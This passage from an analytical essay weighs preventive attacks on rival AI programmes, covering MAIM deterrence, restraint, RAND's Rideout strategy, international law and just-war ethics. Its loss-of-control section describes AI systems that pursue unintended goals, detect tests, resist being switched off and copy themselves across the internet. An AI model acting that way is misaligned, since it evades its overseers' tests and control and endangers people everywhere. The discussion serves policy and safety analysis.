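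| Only one has AGI | Must attack at worse odds or wait to catch up | Last chance to preserve its monopoly |
| Both have AGI | Depends on who improves faster | Depends on who improves faster |

The gap is the same in all four rows, so a government could not determine which phase it was in by measuring the gap. Stokes adds that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or nobody outside the laboratory can observe it. He therefore also wants the government to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems.

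Rehearsing an attack does not commit a government to one. American studies of China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 helped convince officials that bombing it would achieve little, and an exercise on AI might lead to the same conclusion. But public talk of strikes could persuade Chinese leaders that conflict is coming, and that belief is one of the four conditions that make an attack more likely. American planners had a similar worry about the Soviet Union in 1954. Stokes also recommends diplomacy on AI. He thinks its prospects improved after the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

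Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf during its 2026 war with the United States and Israel. Like the Allied raids on the heavy-water plant in Norway, those attacks were part of a war that had begun for other reasons, so they are not evidence that Iran wanted to stop anyone from reaching AGI. They do show that a state at war will attack commercial computing facilities, including in countries that have not joined the fighting. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces. A plateau in AI would not affect that decision.

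### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for avoiding a war over AI relies on the threat of preventive action. The proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other.

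Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most matters without upsetting nuclear deterrence. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overturn the nuclear balance and do as it liked. They expect rivals to sabotage a project that seemed about to achieve such a monopoly, and if every state knows this, none should attempt one. They cite the American debate about China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s as evidence that leaders will contemplate extreme measures when they fear a sudden shift. The United States decided not to attack, however.

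*Demonstrating Restraint*, by L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest, places Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme of the debate on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and several colleagues at the other. MAIM requires only a believable threat of sabotage, so this disagreement matters less than it seems. Sabotage also demands less of the attacker than war does, and the fifth row of the first table showed that an attack that demands little can be worthwhile even against a rival with a flat record.

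Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as in Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of attack would itself keep the balance of power from shifting. If MAIM succeeded, observers might see that no state had pulled ahead and conclude that the threats were unnecessary, but dropping them could end the plateau.

The threat of sabotage deters a state from bidding for dominance only if the sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Suppose the state gains 100 if its bid succeeds and loses 50 if a rival ruins the bid. The state would then lose on average only if the chance of ruin is above two thirds. If the rival would notice the bid 80% of the time and could then stop it 70% of the time, the chance of ruin is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, so the state would still gain on average by going ahead.

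Critics doubt that rivals would notice a breakthrough in time. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that AGI development takes place inside commercial cloud services, which are far harder to monitor than nuclear sites. By contrast, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects closely, because American companies probably lack the security to keep it out. But China might still watch a breakthrough happen without recognising it, because influential people there are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

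False alarms are the opposite problem. Suppose a state makes a bid for dominance in one year out of 20, and its rival detects 80% of these bids but also mistakes ordinary progress for a bid in 10% of the other years. In an average year, the chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%. About seven in ten alarms would therefore be false, and a government that acted on every alarm would mostly be sabotaging ordinary research. The excitement over Kimi K3 in July 2026 suggests that such mistakes are easy to make.

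It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance. If a leader stayed seven months ahead until it reached superintelligence, its rival would see no change in the gap to signal when to act. Mueller describes a dilemma familiar from nuclear strategy, in which a precise red line makes a threat more believable but also lets an opponent know how far it can safely go. Brundage proposes that a coalition agree on safety standards, check compliance, and threaten force only for extreme violations. That would give a clearer threshold, but it would need a level of agreement between Washington and Beijing that does not exist.

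Sabotage could also escalate. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that a state's reaction to an attack on its AI infrastructure will depend on how much its armed forces rely on the targeted system, which the attacker may not know. A strike on what looked like a commercial project could disable part of the victim's defences and seem like the start of a war. The victim might also retaliate in kind, but the prospect of retaliation would not necessarily deter the attacker. Mueller notes that a state losing the race may be willing to accept damage to its own AI industry if the leader loses more.

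For MAIM to last, both countries would have to remain vulnerable. Mueller doubts that the United States could stay vulnerable even if it wanted to, since private companies own most of its AI industry and much of it is redundant. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) question the race that makes such threats seem necessary. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states act rationally to survive, then trying to get it first gives rivals a reason to attack. They think that, under the same assumptions, racing also raises the risk of losing control of the technology, which some people treat as a separate reason for using force.

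*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues against great powers threatening to attack each other to control AI, and instead recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Other researchers have since worked out restraint and resilience in more detail.

### Restraint by the leader

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. Their approach tries to change what rivals expect the United States to do with its power, without reducing that power. It therefore addresses the commitment problem directly, whereas an unchanging balance of power only avoids it.

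*Demonstrating Restraint* identifies two obstacles. One is the size of the power shift. Breaking a promise that would seriously harm a country today may do it little harm once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. The other is that intentions change. New leaders take office, and existing ones may want more once domination is possible.

Most of the usual ways to show good faith fail because a government that wants to dominate gains more from avoiding a preventive attack than one that does not. Suppose that avoiding an attack is worth 30 to the United States if it has no wish to dominate, and 130 if it does, because it would then survive to enjoy its dominance. Either kind of government would give up 25 to avoid the attack, so a gesture of that size would not show which kind it is. A gesture that required giving up 40 would be worse than useless, because only the aggressive government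 would find it worthwhile.

A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its word is more promising. Patell and Guest suggest depositing assets with a third party, which would keep them if the United States attacked. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed the 100 that an aggressive government hopes to gain from domination. If AI made the economy ten times larger, a fixed sum would matter only a tenth as much. They therefore suggest housing many of America's AI chips in another country while American companies use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise, but if the United States had overwhelming military power, it might take them back.

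The strongest promise would be one that the United States could not break. For example, developers could build AI systems that refuse to help destroy another state, but nobody yet knows how to make such refusals reliable. Rivals would also have to be sure that no secret system lacked the safeguard, that the next generation of models would keep it, and that ordinary scientific research by AI would not produce weapons anyway.

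Congress could demand a larger role now in decisions to use force, which would make a sudden attack politically harder. But the Trump administration maintained that it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. New rules for AI weapons might alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were close.

Rivals may not need complete reassurance, because they are uncertain about the threat. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would get it, and a 40% chance that it would use it to destroy their government. They would then estimate the danger at 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 12%. If they would risk war only above 10%, American restraint needs to lower the estimated chance of such an attack only from 40% to 33%. Evidence of a plateau would instead lower the estimated chance that the United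 States gets the advantage, and a drop from 60% to 50% would also reduce the danger to 10%.

A steady gap can also make the leader's promise of restraint easier to believe. Patell and Guest note that restraint need not last forever if rivals expect to catch up. A country seven months behind has to trust the leader for only seven months, though that is still a long time if the leader could use it to make catching up impossible.

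### RAND's Rideout strategy

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making both attacks and breakthroughs less decisive. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The strategy does not prescribe how fast AI should advance or who should lead. It draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when each superpower made sure it could survive an attack and respond.

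In the formula at the start of this section, resilience lowers e, because an attack would do less to stop the programme. Better countermeasures lower L, the loss from letting a rival get ahead. A government that expects to cope with a rival's breakthrough has less reason to prevent it. It also does not need to forecast whether a plateau will last, which some other strategies require. This would help with the disagreement in RAND's exercises, where officials who expected a lasting first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive action.

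| | MAIM | Restraint | Rideout |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tries to change | The chance that a bid for dominance succeeds | What rivals expect a dominant state to do | The damage from an attack or a rival's lead |
| What it requires | Early detection and vulnerable targets | A promise that survives a power shift | Money and cooperation from AI companies |
| Main danger | Sabotage after a false alarm | Rivals do not believe the promise | Rivals strike before protection is complete |
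| Role of a plateau | Threats may be what keeps the balance flat | Can shorten the time the promise must hold | Provides time to prepare |

A government could not pursue all three fully, because MAIM depends on leaving AI projects open to sabotage and Rideout would protect them. Restraint also conflicts with Rideout if it relies on keeping chips within a foreign government's reach. Mueller thinks some measures would help under almost any strategy, particularly the ability to identify who carried out a covert attack. Most protection for AI facilities poses no threat to other countries, unlike a missile build-up.

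Resilience measures such as duplicate facilities and tighter security slow down research, and companies may refuse to pay for protection against an attack they do not expect. Protection also has to be broad, because an attacker can target whatever remains exposed. Resilience deters attacks only if they are expensive, because a state may try very cheap sabotage even when it has little chance of success.

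Preparing defences against an attack could also prompt a rival to attack sooner. In the earlier breakout calculation, A attacked because B was moving its programme underground. A rival that saw the United States protecting its AI industry might likewise conclude that it had to attack soon or never. The danger is smaller if the industry is already too large and scattered for an attack to stop it, which Mueller believes is largely true of the United States. China's capacity is also spread out, with less than 2% of it at Horinger.

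## Legal and moral arguments, and the argument from loss of control over AI

An attack on a rival's AI industry could serve a state's interests and still be unlawful or wrong. In law and in most moral writing on war, the right to use force depends on what the rival has done or is about to do. Trends in relative power matter much less here than in the bargaining models.

### The law on striking first

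Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits member states from threatening or using force against one another. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

The UN Security Council can authorise force before an attack has occurred. Articles 39 and 42 of the UN Charter let it respond to any "threat to the peace", so in principle it could approve a strike on a dangerous AI project. Approval needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China are both permanent members, and either could veto action against itself, because a party to a dispute has to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on force.

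Lawyers disagree about how literally to read Article 51. Some think an attack must have begun. Others think the word "inherent" preserved an older right to act against an imminent attack. The usual test for that right comes from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain also had to show that it had done no more than that necessity required.

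A government that expects a rival's data centre to produce a dangerous model in two years has time to deliberate and a choice of means, so an attack would fail Webster's test however fast the rival is gaining. The Charter also bans threats of force, so openly threatening to bomb data centres, as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction might require, could itself be unlawful. Covert sabotage is harder to classify, because many lawyers count a cyberattack as force only if its effects resemble those of a physical attack.

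In 2002 the George W. Bush administration tried to widen the idea of imminence. Its National Security Strategy made the case for acting first "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The philosopher Henry Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, points out that the administration called this preemption but was describing preventive war. According to the passage quoted in *The "Bush doctrine"*, an article that defends keeping preventive war as an option, the administration's reasons were that rogue states and terrorists might be impossible to deter and that their weapons could do enormous harm. Those reasons concern the kind of enemy and weapon, so they could apply to a hostile state whose relative power had been flat for twenty years.

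In 2016 Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, described imminence differently. He listed several factors to weigh, including the probability and likely scale of an attack and whether the defender would have another chance to act effectively. According to Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith considered this virtually equivalent to the Bush policy, while the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem saw a big difference. The last factor gives trends in rival power some legal weight. A state whose rival has reached a lasting plateau will usually have other chances to act, which counts against imminence unless the rival is moving its programme underground.

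Lawyers who defended Israel's attack on Iran had arguments besides Iran's growing capability. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* treats the attack as a response to an imminent Iranian attack. Writers at the Israel Democracy Institute think it sounder to argue that the June 2025 operation was a new phase of an existing armed conflict between the two countries.

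Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) recounts the American argument for the attack of February 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio claimed that Iran posed an imminent threat because Israel was about to strike it and Iran would then probably hit American bases. If that reasoning is valid, two allies can create the emergency that justifies their own attack, even against a rival whose power has plateaued.

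### Why a rival's growth is not enough

In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued that a state may not attack a neighbour merely because the neighbour is becoming dangerously strong. Only an injury, suffered or threatened, gives a right to go to war, and a state that grows through good government or lawful inheritance injures nobody. In his view, a state's strength becomes a threat when the state also has the will to do harm.

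Vattel then argued that if a powerful neighbour has already shown itself to be unjust, greedy or ambitious, other states may demand guarantees when it is about to become much more powerful, and may fight if it hesitates to give them. Their right to act depends on the probability of the danger combined with its size, much like a modern calculation of expected loss. They should wait for certainty if they risk only a slight loss, but may act on a reasonable presumption if their survival is at stake. His main example was the European powers' fear that Louis XIV of France would control Spain as well, though he admitted that events had since shown their policy to be too suspicious. He recommended alliances against a strong neighbour that behaved well.

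The political theorist Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* that a state may strike first only under what he calls a sufficient threat. The rival must clearly intend to do harm and be actively preparing to do it, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. Past ambition is not enough, and neither is the military build-up of an ordinary arms race, unless it breaks a limit that the two sides have agreed on, formally or tacitly. Walzer objects that a preventive attacker kills soldiers who have so far done nothing threatening. The objection is even stronger if the attack kills engineers at a commercial data centre.

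Walzer's test is looser than Webster's. He defends Israel's first strike in 1967 even though he thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the war. Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and President Gamal Abdel Nasser had announced that his goal in a war would be to destroy Israel. Egypt could keep its regular soldiers in place indefinitely, while Israel relied on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long, so Israel's position was getting worse each week. In Walzer's account, that decline helped to justify the attack only because Egypt had also shown hostile intent and prepared for war.

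In an article first published in 2004, the philosopher David Luban (2016) defends the ban on preventive war, arguing that a general permission would make wars too frequent. He makes an exception, under certain conditions, for serious threats from rogue states. This exception is hard to apply to the United States and China, since each could call the other a rogue state.

Shue develops a related objection that goes back to the strategist Thomas Schelling. If states generally respect a rule against striking first, each can afford to wait, because its rival is probably waiting too. If they accept preventive war as legitimate, each has to worry that the other will strike first out of the same fear. Shue considers this a more serious problem than Luban does, though he grants that it does not apply to terrorists who would attack whatever anyone else did. A general right to preventive war could bring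 back the fear of surprise attack even between two states whose relative power has not changed.

Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, would permit preventive war only under institutions that hold governments to account. A state that wanted to attack would have to do the following:

- Enter into a contract with a diverse group of other states.
- Present its evidence to the Security Council.
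- Agree in advance to an impartial evaluation after the attack.

If the evaluators found that the attacking state had made false claims or used excessive force, it would face sanctions. States that had wrongly opposed the attack could face sanctions too. A government blocked in the Council could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would have its own procedures.

The scheme would have discouraged the invasion of Iraq in 2003, because investigators could search the country afterwards and test the American claims. An attack on an AI project would be much harder to evaluate. If bombing destroyed a half-trained model, nobody could establish what the finished one would have done. China would also be unlikely to accept a coalition of democracies as an impartial judge, and it is unclear who could impose sanctions on either China or the United States.

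### Last resort on a plateau

If a rival's growth alone never justified war, the end of that growth doesn't remove a justification. The end of growth does make it harder to argue that war is the last resort.

Leaders who expect their odds in a war to collapse within two years could argue that they have no time to negotiate. If the rival's power has plateaued, they cannot make that argument, and they would find it difficult to defend attacking before they had tried negotiation. Walzer's condition that waiting must greatly increase the risk is also hard to meet if leaders expect the plateau to last.

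Leaders who fear a breakout can still say that time is short, even if the rival's power has been flat. They then need evidence of the breakout and, on Walzer's view, of hostile intent. In *Preventive war is wrong*, Reichberg and Syse (2025) begin from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius's warning that fear of being wronged is the greatest spur to doing wrong. They think the attacks on Iran failed an important moral test.

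### The argument from loss of control

Another argument for attacking a rival's AI project is that the AI might escape human control and harm everyone, including the country that built it. This argument does not depend on the balance of power.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to take the risk of losing control over AI seriously. Developers may specify a goal badly. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Leading systems can often detect tests, so good test results may be misleading. A system can also achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so it could resist its makers without being hostile to them. It might do harm as a side effect, for instance by using resources that people need.

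The argument for attack then takes four steps:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system might pursue goals that nobody intended.
2. It could copy itself over the internet, so the harm would not stop at a border.
3. People could stop it only before it became superintelligent.
4. If the government responsible will not stop the project in time, others may do so by force.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from a similar point in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They say that a state that accidentally loses control of its AI endangers all the others, and they give this as a reason rivals might threaten sabotage.

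The danger of losing control over AI depends on its absolute capability. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous at a capability of 100 on some scale, that state A's AI is at 80 and state B's is at 40, and that both double every year. A's AI is always twice as capable as B's, so the balance between them stays the same. A still reaches the dangerous level after about four months, and B after about sixteen. Only a plateau in AI progress below the dangerous level would remove the threat.

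A stable balance of power can even increase the danger of losing control over AI if the two states are level. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and tempt developers to loosen restraints. They also discuss the opposing view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wants the United States to keep a healthy lead so that it can use part of it for safety work. A country seven months ahead could pause for up to seven months without losing first place, while a country that is level with its rival could not pause at all without falling behind. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use its lead this way, since the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

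### Danger without hostile intent

The usual grounds for using force fit the danger of losing control over AI poorly. A laboratory accident is not an armed attack, so Article 51 of the UN Charter does not obviously apply. Vattel required the will to do harm, and Walzer requires a clear intent to injure. Luban rules out preventive war against threats whose gravity does not come from the target's intentional acts, because allowing it would justify too many wars.

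A defender of the argument can reply that recklessness is also a choice, and that a government does wrong when it knowingly risks everyone's lives, even if it hopes to avoid disaster. In 1967 British aircraft bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian tanker, to burn the oil that was threatening the English coast, and no government protested. Lawyers discuss the case under the plea of necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation to escape a grave and imminent peril. But the plea cannot excuse aggression. The tanker had also been abandoned, while a data centre in China or the United States has workers inside and is protected by a nuclear-armed government.

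If this reply succeeds, the country closest to building a dangerous system would be the most legitimate target, a conclusion defenders may not want. That country is probably the United States at present, so China would have the better claim to attack.

### What an attacker would need to know

Nobody knows how likely a loss of control is. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI systems had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043, though this is not a prediction that people would lose control of them. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence the same year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large risk to human existence or that they pose none.

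This uncertainty is a good reason to take precautions but a weaker reason for war, because an attack could itself cause a catastrophe. Under Vattel's rule, even a very small chance of extinction could justify force, and governments could use the same argument to justify attacking biological laboratories or any other research that could conceivably lead to disaster.

In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, the philosopher Randall Dipert (2006) makes the attacker's knowledge central to the morality of preventive war. To justify an attack by the risk of losing control over AI, the attacker would need to know a great deal about the rival's system. A satellite can help to show how large a rival's data centre is, but not what goals the system inside has learned, which the rival's own engineers may not know either. An attacker could therefore be fairly sure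 that a rival was building a powerful system, yet have almost no evidence about whether it would stay under control.

Clear evidence of danger might also make an attack unnecessary. Unlike proof of a coming power shift, proof that a system is about to escape control gives the rival building it a strong reason to stop, because its own people would suffer too. Showing the rival this evidence is therefore an alternative to bombing. It could fail if the rival's leaders thought the evidence was a trick to slow them down, or would rather risk disaster than come second.

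### The attacker's own programme

A government that attacks to prevent a loss of control over AI, but keeps building similar systems itself, removes only part of the danger. If each of two projects independently had a 10% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one would escape would be 19%, and stopping one project would lower it to 10%.

| Policy | Attacker's project | Rival's project | Chance that at least one escapes |
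|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| An attack halves the rival's risk | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| The attacker halves its own risk instead | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| An attack ends the rival's project | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| An attack makes both sides hurry | 15% | 15% | 27.8% |
| Both accept strict limits | 2% | 2% | 4% |

If a state halved the risk from its own AI project, it would do as much good as an attack that halved the rival's risk, without using force. A state that has not tried this cannot claim that force is its last resort. An attack could also increase the risk. It might drive the rival's government into secrecy, as the Osirak raid did Iraq's, and lead it to take fewer precautions with its AI.

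The argument from loss of control is more consistent when it comes from a state that has stopped its own dangerous AI work or never did any, but few such states could do much damage to the Chinese or American AI industry.

### War between nuclear states

An attack that halves the rival's risk lowers the total chance of disaster by 4.5 percentage points. If a nuclear war would be as bad as a loss of control, the attack is worthwhile only if it adds less than 4.5 points to the chance of one. If a loss of control is ten times as bad, the limit rises to 45 points. If it is more than about 22 times as bad, the attack seems worthwhile even if nuclear war is certain to follow.

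Someone who thinks that a loss of control would mean extinction, and who counts all the future generations it would prevent, could easily accept a ratio above 22. The whole case then depends on that ratio and on a guess that the attack would halve the risk. If the attack made both sides hurry, as in the fifth row of the table, it would raise the total risk and no ratio could justify it. A nuclear war might delay AI for decades by destroying chip factories, but it would also kill enormous numbers of people and wreck the institutions that a safer second attempt would need.

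Sabotage is easier to defend because it need not kill anyone, but an intruder who interferes with a system in training could disable the monitoring that keeps it under control. Sabotage also has to come early, because destroying the original data centre achieves little once a system has copied itself elsewhere.

### Verified limits as an alternative

Rendall and colleagues argue against racing because of the danger of losing control of AI. They want the United States to work on AI safety, both alone and with other countries, and they doubt that China is yet racing to superintelligence. Other researchers have proposed international limits on advanced AI or a worldwide pause. In the table, strict limits on both sides reduce the danger far more than any attack, but only if both comply.

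Verification is the main difficulty with capping AI capabilities. Governments would have to accept intrusive monitoring, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If training a dangerous system took 100,000 chips today and that number halved every year, inspectors would have to find sites with about 3,000 chips after five years and about 100 after ten. A cap could give safety research more time, but it would become steadily harder to enforce. Rendall and colleagues therefore think that steering AI towards uses that favour defenders may be more feasible than capping its capabilities.

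A steady balance of power can make it easier for states to agree to stop. Two equal states give up no advantage by stopping together, but a state that is behind may fear that a freeze would keep it behind permanently. The steady lag of Chinese models behind American ones is therefore less helpful than parity would be.

An agreement would also change what counts as a threat. Under Walzer's test, breaking an agreed limit can be threatening in a way that ordinary competition is not, although he would still require hostile intent and preparation. If a state secretly built a forbidden system, others could cite a specific violation, and inspectors could supply the evidence that an outside attacker now lacks. The Charter would still prohibit a unilateral strike in response, and China or the United States could still veto Security Council authorization for one.
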